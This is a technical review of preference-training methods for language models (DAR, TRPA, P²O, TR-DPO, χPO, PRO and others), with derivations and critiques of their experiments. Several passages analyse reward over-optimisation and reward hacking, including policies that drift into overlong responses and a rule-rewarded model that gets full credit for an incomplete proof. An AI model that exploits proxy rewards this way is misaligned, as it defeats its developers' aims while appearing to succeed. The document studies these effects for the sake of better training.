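maximise: expected A(x, y) − β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

A is the advantage, here the reward minus the latest policy's average reward on the same prompt. β sets the total strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two models.

For one prompt, the bracket is

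Σ π(y) · ( log π(y) − α · log π₀(y) − (1 − α) · log π_t(y) )

The last two terms add up to minus the logarithm of π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). Dividing that product by its sum over all responses, C, makes it a probability distribution, so the bracket equals

KL(π ‖ π_mix) − log C, where π_mix = π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) / C

C doesn't depend on π, so the two penalties act exactly like a single penalty for diverging from a reference model that lies between the starting model and the latest policy. Suppose the starting model writes responses A and B equally often, and the latest policy writes A 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1). With α = 0.5, the combined reference has odds of √9, or 3 to 1, and writes A 75% of the time. With α = 0.1, it writes A 88% of the time.

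The optimum has the same form as for any single reference model:

π_opt = π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β) / Z

Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), the algorithm that He and colleagues built on this formula, moves the policy towards π_opt by minimising KL(π_opt ‖ π). The only part of that divergence that depends on π is −Σ π_opt · log π. Writing π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) as π_t · (π₀/π_t)^α turns the sum into an average over responses sampled from the latest policy:

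DAR loss = −average of [ (π₀/π_t)^α · exp(A/β) · log π(y | x) ]

The derivation drops 1/Z, which affects only how much each prompt counts. The resulting update is supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, with a weight on each one.

When α and β are both 0.5, a response with an advantage of 1 has an advantage factor of exp(2), or 7.4. If the latest policy is 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write that response, the drift factor is the square root of 1/7.4, or 0.37, so the weight is 2.7. Without drift, the weight would be 7.4. A response with an advantage of −1 and no drift gets a weight of 0.14.

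Because all the weights are positive, the loss never directly lowers the probability of a bad response, which becomes rarer only because better ones gain more. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also derived a weighted supervised loss from the optimum, but they used a fixed set of responses and the starting model as the only reference. They prefer positive weights because a negative weight leaves the loss with no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it by making a bad response ever less likely.

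### Where repeated updates lead

Each round of DAR has a new π_t, so the optimum of one round isn't where training ends. If training settles down, the next policy equals the latest one. Putting the same π on both sides of the formula for the optimum and solving for it gives

π = π₀ · exp( A/(α·β) ) / Z

This is the ordinary KL-regularised optimum with a penalty strength of α·β instead of β. The penalty for moving away from the latest policy vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it affects the course of training but not the final policy. Only the α share of the penalty limits how far the final policy is from the starting model.

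The table shows the effect in the earlier example, which has a bland response A, a good response B and an overrated wrong response C. It gives expected true reward with β = 1, assuming each round reaches its optimum and the reward model never changes. With α = 1 the reference model stays fixed, and with α = 0 the latest policy replaces it completely in every round.

| Rounds | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0 |
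|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.32 | −0.90 |

With α = 0, k rounds at strength β lead to the same policy as one round at strength β/k, and the true reward keeps falling. With α = 0.1, it levels off at −0.42, the same value as for a fixed reference model with β = 0.1. DAR also divides the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. As the policy's responses become more alike in score, this magnifies the remaining differences and makes the effective limit on how far the policy can move even looser.

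### The experiments with PPO and DAR

He et al. first added the second KL penalty to PPO. They trained Qwen2-7B on the Anthropic Helpfulness dialogues and used a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to score each response from 1 to 10. The Dual-PPO variant drops clipping, while Dual-PPO-Clip keeps it. The penalties in the table follow from each run's values of α and β.

| Method | Reward | Win rate over starting model | Win rate over PPO | Penalty towards starting model | Penalty towards latest policy |
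|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – | 0.03 | none, but clipping |
| Dual-PPO | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% | 0.009 | 0.001, plus clipping |

The best variant is nearly ordinary PPO. It uses clipping, its penalty for moving away from the latest policy is tiny, and its penalty for moving away from the starting model is less than a third of PPO's. The search for PPO's settings included a β of 0.01, so a weaker penalty alone may not explain the gain. But both dual variants used three times PPO's learning rate and went through each batch once instead of four times, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from that of the second penalty. Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the table's scores are proxy rewards and can't show whether the policies over-optimised them.

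The DAR results use a separate judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and three training runs per method. Across summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, DAR's best checkpoints beat the starting model 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, 83.6% for online DPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO comes from summaries, where DAR won 98.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 83.0%. On harmless dialogue they were almost equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%. With a newer base model (Qwen2.5-7B), a different training judge and GPT-5.1 as the final judge, DAR averaged 82.6% and the best rival 76.7%. The lead was smaller with a learned reward model and longer responses, where DAR's length-corrected win rate over its starting model on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO, a relative of GRPO.

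None of these experiments tests long reasoning. Outputs were limited to 64 tokens for summaries, 256 for dialogue and 1,000 for the run with a learned reward model, and the policies were chat models. Reporting each method's best checkpoint also hides any decline after the peak, where over-optimisation would appear.

He and colleagues also plot reward against KL divergence and find that DAR gets more reward with less divergence. For DAR, however, they plot the combined divergence, which at α = 0.1 gives nine-tenths of the weight to distance from the latest policy. For the rival methods, they plot the full distance from the starting model, so the plot doesn't show that DAR stayed closer to the starting model.

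The most useful test for over-optimisation varied α with β fixed at 0.05. Lowering α raised measured performance and made responses longer. At α = 0, with no tie to the starting model, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them had no end-of-response token. He and colleagues call this reward hacking. This behaviour fits the formula for the long-run optimum, in which a smaller α lets the policy move further from the starting model and α = 0 removes the limit.

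The starting model constrained the policy only weakly, even in the main runs. With those runs' settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the advantage factor is exp(20 · A), and DAR caps the whole weight at 20. A response just 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. The loss therefore works almost like a filter that keeps the better responses and discards the rest. For a response one standard deviation above average, the drift factor does not bring the weight below the cap until the policy is e^170 times as likely as the starting model to write it. As a result, the starting model influences the update mainly through responses with nearly average scores.

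The supervised form of the loss seems to matter as much as the two penalties. When He and colleagues optimised the same objective with an ordinary policy gradient, the reward collapsed, and Dual-PPO's results varied much more between runs than DAR's. But the policy-gradient version had no cap on its weights, so the cap may explain part of the difference.

### A trust region for preference training on reasoning tasks

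Trust Region Preference Approximation (TRPA) applies the same two kinds of closeness to reasoning models. Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, designed it for logic and mathematics problems with known answers. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, and fixed rules sort them into four levels:

- Level 1: correct format and correct answer
- Level 2: correct format but a factual error
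- Level 3: correct format but incomplete or illogical reasoning
- Level 4: wrong format, for example no marked-off reasoning trace

TRPA then pairs responses from different levels, with the one at the better level as the chosen response. The loss on these pairs is

−log σ( b · [ log( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) ] ) + λ · KL(π_old ‖ π)

This is the DPO loss if b = β and the second term is removed. π_old is the policy that generated the responses, and λ sets how strongly the update is kept close to it. The KL term is a forward KL, so it mainly discourages the loss of old behaviour.

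The coefficient b equals β for most pairs, but is a larger multiple of β when the chosen response is at Level 1. This makes a correct answer count for more at first and less later. With β = 0.1 and a multiple of 2, the pair's pull on the policy starts out twice as strong as it would be with b = β. Once the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 20 nats, the pull is less than a third as strong.

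TRPA also learns from groups whose responses are all at the same level, which give GRPO no signal. If all the responses are at Level 1, the loss keeps only the chosen half of the formula, which raises their probability. If all are at the same lower level, it keeps only the rejected half.

Su and colleagues argue that online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to freshly generated pairs, optimises the wrong objective. Even at the KL-regularised optimum, where the policy's margins predict every preference probability correctly, the DPO loss isn't zero. It is 0.69 for a pair on which judges split evenly and 0.20 for a pair on which 95% of them agree. The policy could therefore lower its average loss by moving away from the optimum and generating pairs with more predictable outcomes, for example by adding some obviously bad responses. Subtracting the unavoidable part of each pair's loss removes this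 incentive.

The argument is correct for a gradient that includes the policy's effect on which pairs it samples. Ordinary online DPO leaves that effect out, as GRPO's KL loss does, and the rest of the gradient is zero at the optimum. The argument also does not apply in TRPA's own setting, where rules decide that a correct answer always beats a wrong one. Judges then never disagree, so the unavoidable part of the loss is zero for every pair.

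Labels this certain create a different problem, because the Bradley–Terry model gives a response that wins every comparison an infinitely higher reward. The loss always falls as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it, whatever the value of β. In practice, training relies on the shrinking gradient, the KL term and the end of the run to stop the margin growing.

TRPA has a proof that its updates steadily improve the policy, under a condition similar to the one behind older trust-region methods. The proof bounds how much the change in the policy's responses can raise the preference loss. That bound uses the square root of the largest KL divergence on any prompt, whereas the practical loss uses the average KL divergence and a coefficient the developer chooses. The guarantee also concerns the preference loss, so its value depends on how well the rules label the pairs.

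### What TRPA achieved, and whether rules end reward hacking

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on 4,500 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Average accuracy rose from 19.1% to 93.8%. The policy also learned a method that carried over to harder puzzles. The training puzzles had three to seven people, but accuracy on puzzles with eight rose from 1% to 86%, compared with 67% for Logic-RL, an earlier model trained with a rule-based reward.

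They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 57% to 63%, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens.

On the logic puzzles, TRPA finished well ahead of GRPO, but it finished behind GRPO when it used the same coefficient for all levels. The trust region alone therefore doesn't explain TRPA's advantage, which depended on the extra weight on correct answers.

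The evidence on stability has a similar weakness. Su and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Late in training, entropy stayed between 0.01 and 0.1 under TRPA and varied more under GRPO. But it was just as steady under online DPO, which has no KL term towards the previous policy, so the steadiness may come from the preference loss rather than that term. TRPA did produce shorter responses than online DPO throughout training, so it reached its results with less computation.

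According to Su and colleagues, TRPA "naturally eliminates" reward hacking because it has no reward function. They don't test this directly, and the reasoning is weak because the four levels are a reward with four possible values. Turning them into pairs discards the size of the differences, which helps when a reward model occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake, but not when the order is wrong. In the example with three responses, ranking C above B was enough to ruin the policy.

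A policy can still exploit whatever the rules fail to check. One of the paper's own examples shows how this could begin. The trained model identifies two cases, checks only one, finds no contradiction and gives the correct answer. The shortcut works because the puzzle has a single solution, and the response earns Level 1, but a proof would also have to rule out the other case. A single example can't show that training taught this habit, and it may be a sensible shortcut for puzzles. But a rule that checks only the format and the answer rewards a lucky or incomplete argument as much as a complete one. TRPA's protection against hacking comes from the close match between rule and goal, as it does for GRPO with checkable rewards.

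### Clipping DPO around a recent snapshot

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies PPO's clipping to offline DPO. Its method, P²O, takes a snapshot of the policy before each batch and trains on that batch several times. It multiplies each implicit reward in the margin by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the snapshot, and clips that ratio to between 0.85 and 1.15. As in PPO, a separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

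The evidence is very limited. Liu and colleagues used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per dataset, and models of at most 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one, but they didn't measure the quality of the policy's own responses. With 100 test pairs, a score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. P²O scored higher than DPO on Anthropic's dialogues with all three models. On Orca, a dataset focused on reasoning, it scored lower than DPO with the two larger models (63% against 77%, and 73% against 80%).

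A test on GPT-2, the smallest model, is more informative about the two limits. Without clipping, the average KL divergence per token reached about 61 nats and accuracy fell to about 48%. Without the penalty towards the starting model, the divergence was only 0.92 nats, compared with 0.79 for the full method, and accuracy was slightly higher than with the full method. In this short run the danger came from oversized steps, so limiting step size with clipping mattered more than the penalty. But clipping only removes the incentive to move further and doesn't pull back a policy that has already gone too far. It failed too when the number of updates per batch rose from three to five, and the divergence again passed 60 nats.

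### Moving the reference model during DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) updates the reference model during DPO. The hard version of its method, TR-DPO, replaces the reference model with the current policy after a set number of steps. The soft version replaces it at every step with a weighted average of the reference model's and the current policy's parameters.

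Updating the reference model is meant to stop DPO from getting stuck. In ordinary DPO, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses often fall together, and some of the lost probability goes to responses that appear in no pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that DPO can't easily reverse this once the margins are large, because the loss is then nearly flat. Replacing the reference model with the current policy resets every margin to zero, so a pair whose weight in the update had shrunk to 0.007 returns to a weight of 0.5.

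The soft version updates the reference model by averaging it with the policy. In the tests on Pythia models, the policy had a 60% weight in each new average, so the reference model trailed the policy by less than one step on average. Margins have no time to grow, so the gradient from every pair stays almost at full strength. With such settings, the loss does little to keep the policy near its starting point, and how far it moves depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

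On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, fine-tuned for chat, TR-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 18.2% to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. That DPO figure, however, came from another team's run of the same set-up. The gain was smaller when training started from the finished Llama 3 chat model, where the win rate rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones.

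The results on Pythia models, judged by GPT-4, were mixed. At 2.8 billion parameters, soft TR-DPO beat DPO in 42.4% of dialogue comparisons and lost in 32.4%. At 6.9 billion, the soft version lost more comparisons than it won on both dialogue and summaries, while the hard version won more than it lost on both. At 12 billion, both versions won on dialogue and lost on summaries.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how quality changed with KL divergence from the starting model, using the smallest Pythia model and a range of values of β. DPO and TR-DPO were about equal at low divergence. As divergence grew, DPO's quality began to fall earlier, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak at a larger divergence. TR-DPO was better than DPO at the same divergence in this higher range, so it does more than loosen the KL penalty. GPT-4 scored responses to only 150 provocative prompts for this test, and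 none of the policies wrote reasoning traces.

### What a moving reference model gives up

Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens the tie to the starting model, but they consider this harmless as long as quality improves. When α = 0, running k complete stages of DPO, each starting from the previous stage's policy, reduces the effective strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model from β to β/k.

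Their figures are consistent with this. With a hard update every 512 steps, a run on the dialogue data has two updates and so three stages. TR-DPO with β = 0.03 ended up as far from the starting model as ordinary DPO with β = 0.01, which is exactly the threefold ratio the formula gives. The exact match is partly luck, because the last stage was short and no stage reached its optimum.

Offline training has an additional problem because every stage learns from the same pairs. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one response to another, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a reward difference of 1. The first stage of DPO aims for a margin of 1. Replacing the reference model resets the margin to zero, and the next stage aims for another 1 from the same labels. After three stages the margin relative to the starting model is 3, as if 95% of annotators had agreed. The procedure counts the same evidence,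 including any errors, three times. Collecting new judgements at each stage would at least add information about the policy's current responses.

The number of times the reference model can be replaced without harming the policy varies widely. Replacing it every 64 steps means about 19 replacements for the smallest Pythia model in a run on dialogue, where TR-DPO lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%. Replacing it every 32 steps means about 14 replacements for Llama 3 in its shorter run, and this was the best hard-update setting tested on AlpacaEval 2. Updating more often than every 16 steps destabilised training. The loss does not show when the reference model has been replaced too often, because each replacement resets the measured distance to zero. Developers who replace the reference model therefore need to keep the original, at least to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

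## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Policies trained with DPO also over-optimise, even though DPO has no separate reward model for them to exploit. The implicit reward is the proxy, and training keeps widening the gap in this reward between preferred and rejected responses while the responses the policy generates get worse.

### The measured decline

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made the first systematic measurements of this decline. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They compared three losses, each a function of the margin m:

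- DPO: −log σ(m)
- IPO: (m − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, IPO's is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, and SLiC's stops falling once the margin reaches 1. The researchers trained policies with each loss at seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. In most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak penalty, the win rate peaked within the first quarter of the data. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. IPO over-optimised less than the other two losses, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

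Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A quadratic like their best-of-n formula fitted about equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either formula.

A developer can't easily find the peak from training statistics. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no clear relation to the loss or to the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. The policy still over-optimised when Rafailov and colleagues added a penalty on length, so the problem isn't only that DPO policies learn to write too much.

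### How both responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both log-probabilities fall. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one with −105, and training takes them to −110 and −135. The gap grows from 5 to 25. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −90 and the rejected one had fallen to −115.

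Some decline in the probability of the chosen responses is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, so they resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference model, log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any policy that moves away from the reference model therefore makes such responses less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and dropped only after their probability had fallen past a certain point.

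In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived when a single DPO update lowers the chosen response. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, so for a small step

change in log π(chosen) is proportional to g_c · (g_c − g_r)

change in log π(rejected) is proportional to g_r · (g_c − g_r)

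Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change gives the squared length of g_c − g_r, which is never negative, so the gap never shrinks. But the chosen response loses probability whenever g_c · g_r is larger than the squared length of g_c, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. If their lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the chosen response changes by −0.6 units and the rejected one by −2.4.

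### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain the probability that these two lose. The pair itself contributes almost nothing, because a log-probability of −100 is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But the update changes parameters that the policy uses for every response, so similar responses also lose probability.

The preference data don't determine which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, X, Y and Z. One annotator prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to X, and no pair contains Z. If the reference model gives X and Y equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probabilities. A policy that writes X and Y 49% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 1% of the time each and Z 98% of the time.

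They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair to choose paths through a branching tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto a few paths outside the training data. Results varied between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect when many policies fit the data equally well.

Jian and colleagues argue that DPO often makes the policy's most likely response even more likely. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12, sampled 500 responses, and built DPO pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely response. Training made the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted response also became more likely. If a model's most likely response is wrong, DPO can therefore reinforce it even when it is absent from the training pairs.

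The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities, helps to explain this. If each response had its own logit, a gradient step that lowered one response's log-probability would raise the logit of every other response in proportion to that other response's current probability, so the most likely alternative would gain the most.

### Why mathematical reasoning makes it worse

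Correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem often share equations, notation and intermediate results. A rejected trace may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole trace. If two traces begin with identical text, that text cancels out of the loss. The harm comes from similar steps after the traces diverge, because making them less likely in the rejected trace also makes them less likely in correct ones.

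*Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients on MATH problems with gradients on chat dialogues and film reviews. On MATH, the push towards the chosen trace and the push away from the rejected one were more nearly opposite, and the push away was consistently larger. Under these conditions, the chosen trace loses probability.

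An older remedy adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(chosen | x) / length of the chosen response

α sets the strength of the added term. In the earlier example, if the chosen response has 100 tokens and α is 1, the term adds 1.1 to the loss when the log-probability is −110 and 0.9 when it is −90. The loss is therefore lower for the outcome in which the chosen response becomes more likely. This version is called Reasoning Preference Optimization (RPO). A related method, DPO-Positive, adds a term meant to stop the chosen response's probability from falling.

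Neither remedy directly limits how far training lowers the probability of the rejected trace. In tests by Oh and colleagues, accuracy averaged over three models and two mathematics benchmarks was 61.1% with DPO, 61.3% with RPO and 60.0% with DPO-Positive.

### Braking before the damage

DPO already has a brake. Both gradients carry the weight β · σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. Oh and colleagues argue that this brake responds too late, because by the time the margin is large, training has already made useful shared steps less likely. Their method, Future Policy Aware (FPA) preference learning, computes the weight from a prediction of where the policy is heading:

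future logits = (1 + λ) · current logits − λ · reference logits

With the default λ of 0.5, the predicted policy's logits are 1.5 times as far from the reference model's logits as the current policy's are. FPA uses the prediction only to compute the weights, and the gradients still come from the current policy. Training already computes the logits of the current policy and the reference model, so FPA adds almost no computation.

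Ignoring a normalising term, the prediction multiplies DPO's margin by 1.5. When the margin m is 2, this lowers σ(−m) from 0.12 to 0.05. A 50% larger β with a correspondingly lower learning rate would have a similar effect, so ordinary tuning might give DPO part of FPA's gain.

FPA can help SimPER more because SimPER weights each response separately. Each weight is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, divided by the response's length. When FPA predicts that a rejected response is about to become much less likely, it reduces the push against that response and leaves the push towards the chosen one almost unchanged.

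Oh and colleagues tested FPA on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They sampled solutions and formed pairs according to whether the final answer was correct. The table averages accuracy over the three models on MATH500, which is drawn from MATH, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before preference training, the average was 55.5%.

| Loss | Without FPA | With FPA |
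|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.1% | 62.3% |
| RPO | 61.3% | 63.2% |
| SimPER | 61.9% | 64.5% |

The largest gain was for SimPER with the Qwen model, from 67.1% to 72.8% on MATH500. In a longer SimPER run, accuracy collapsed after about 25,000 steps, as the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected traces fell sharply. FPA is meant to prevent this failure, and it did so even when it changed only the weight on the rejected trace. Changing only the weight on the chosen trace did not help. The labels came from checking answers, so mistaken preferences are unlikely to have caused the collapse.

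Oh and colleagues also tested whether a lower learning rate would have the same effect as FPA, and they conclude that it would not. They are right about SimPER, but for DPO on MATH500 the lower learning rate gave 66.8% and FPA 66.5%, a difference well within measurement error. FPA was ahead on GSM8K, by 82.0% to 80.7%. When FPA looked too far ahead, at λ = 10, SimPER did about as well as it did without FPA.

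### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace over-optimisation to responses that the preference data barely cover. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep the policy away from these. They measure coverage by

C = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses y drawn from π

C is 1 when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produces. It equals one plus twice the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

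C matters because it limits how much a reward learned from the reference model's responses can mislead the policy. An average over the policy's responses is an average over the reference model's responses with each one weighted by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √( C · mean squared error on the reference model's responses )

KL divergence is a poor measure of this risk. When the policy produces a response half the time and the reference model produces it 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats, as before, and C is about 250. If the reference model instead produces it once in a million times, the KL divergence rises only to 6.2 nats, but C rises to about 250,000, and the bound on the error becomes 32 times as large.

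Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), therefore penalises both divergences. It keeps the form of the DPO loss but changes the link function, which converts the probability ratio z = π/π_ref into an implicit reward:

DPO: β · log z

χPO: β · (z + log z)

The extra z comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm is still needed because, under a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of zero, in which case the formula linking reward to probability no longer holds. χPO also clips the margin, because z can become very large.

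If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. Under the χPO penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. The reference model writes an ordinary response with a true reward of 0.5 half the time, and a worthless one 40% of the time. It also writes two rare responses 5% of the time each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Ten preference pairs may well contain neither rare response. If the learner then guesses wrongly which of the two is good, solving for the two optimal policies gives these expected true rewards:

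| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The reference model scores 0.30. χPO tolerates a much smaller β, but at β = 0.05 the trained model still produces the bad rare response 45% of the time. DPO also does reasonably well here at the right β, so Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to prove that it can fail at every β. They show that adding a likelihood term for the reference model's responses doesn't remove this problem in general.

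### What the χPO guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well. It isn't guaranteed to find the best possible policy, because the data may not cover that policy's responses.

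The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the language model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty and that its implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. Finally, training must find the best solution to the χPO loss, and nobody can guarantee this for a neural network. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a guarantee of this kind without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

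The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
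| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At a standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods performed about equally. χPO did better when training ran too long or the penalty was too weak, though its own performance also declined by the fourth pass at β = 0.05.

χPO doesn't fully solve the problem of both responses falling together. In the earlier example the chosen response ends up e¹⁰ times less likely than at the start, so z is 0.00005, and adding it to log z changes almost nothing. The new link function helps sooner than that, because it multiplies the gradient of each response by 1 + z. If the rejected response has become very unlikely while the chosen one is still near its starting probability, the push towards the chosen response is twice as strong as the push away from the rejected one. Once both have fallen far, χPO behaves like DPO.

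### Restoring the missing regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, deal with the joint fall directly. They split the DPO loss into two parts. If a share p of judges prefers one response to another, and m is the margin between them, then

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m) = −(p − ½) · m − ½ · [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The part containing p pushes the policy towards the preferred response. The rest is a regulariser that is lowest when m = 0, so it holds the policy near the reference model. It doesn't depend on the labels, so DPO could compute it for every pair of possible responses, but does so only for the labelled pairs. Within a pair, its value doesn't show whether both responses have become less likely.

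Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) includes all the unlabelled responses by treating them as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so PRO needs no extra samples. In the earlier example, the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 before and after training, so its implicit reward stays near 0. At β = 0.1, the chosen response has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected one −3. DPO's regulariser depends only on the difference of 2 between them. PRO also penalises each reward's distance from 0, which pulls both back up.

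Guo and colleagues prove that if the regulariser is strong enough for PRO to have an optimum, then at that optimum, relative to the unlabelled responses, the chosen response has gained probability and the rejected response has lost probability. But PRO doesn't control how probability moves among the unlabelled responses. Together they have almost all the probability from the start, so fixing their total does little to stop a bad one from becoming common.

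As Pythia-6.9B was trained on Anthropic's chat data, its responses grew much longer and their win rate fell under DPO, while both length and win rate stayed steady under PRO. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, considered conciseness, which counted against DPO. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general instructions and reported each method's best result over several values of β. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 20.2% for PRO and 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%.

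PRO can also learn from ratings of single responses. In one such test, researchers discarded 99% of the responses labelled as good, and the trained Pythia model's win rate was only 5.6%. Increasing β up to a hundredfold didn't solve the problem, but strengthening the regulariser independently of β raised the win rate to 57.2%.

### Reweighting data that no longer match the policy

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from essentially the same regulariser. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

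log 2 − m/2 + m²/8

The m² term pulls the policy towards the reference model. When pairs are sampled from the current policy, the term's gradient is proportional to that of the KL penalty. Offline DPO computes the term on pairs from the reference model, so it stops working as a KL penalty once the policy has moved away from that model.

Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each pair by

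w = π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) · π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)

A pair gets a larger weight w if the current policy is more likely to write it. The researchers cap w, as RPG does with its importance weights. In the earlier example, w is e⁻¹⁰ · e⁻³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

When both responses in a pair have become too unlikely, PRO raises their probabilities again, whereas importance sampling stops training on the pair. Importance sampling therefore acts like early stopping for individual pairs. It can prevent further damage but can't restore a chosen response that has already lost most of its probability. It also provides no information about the responses the policy now writes instead, because nobody has labelled them.

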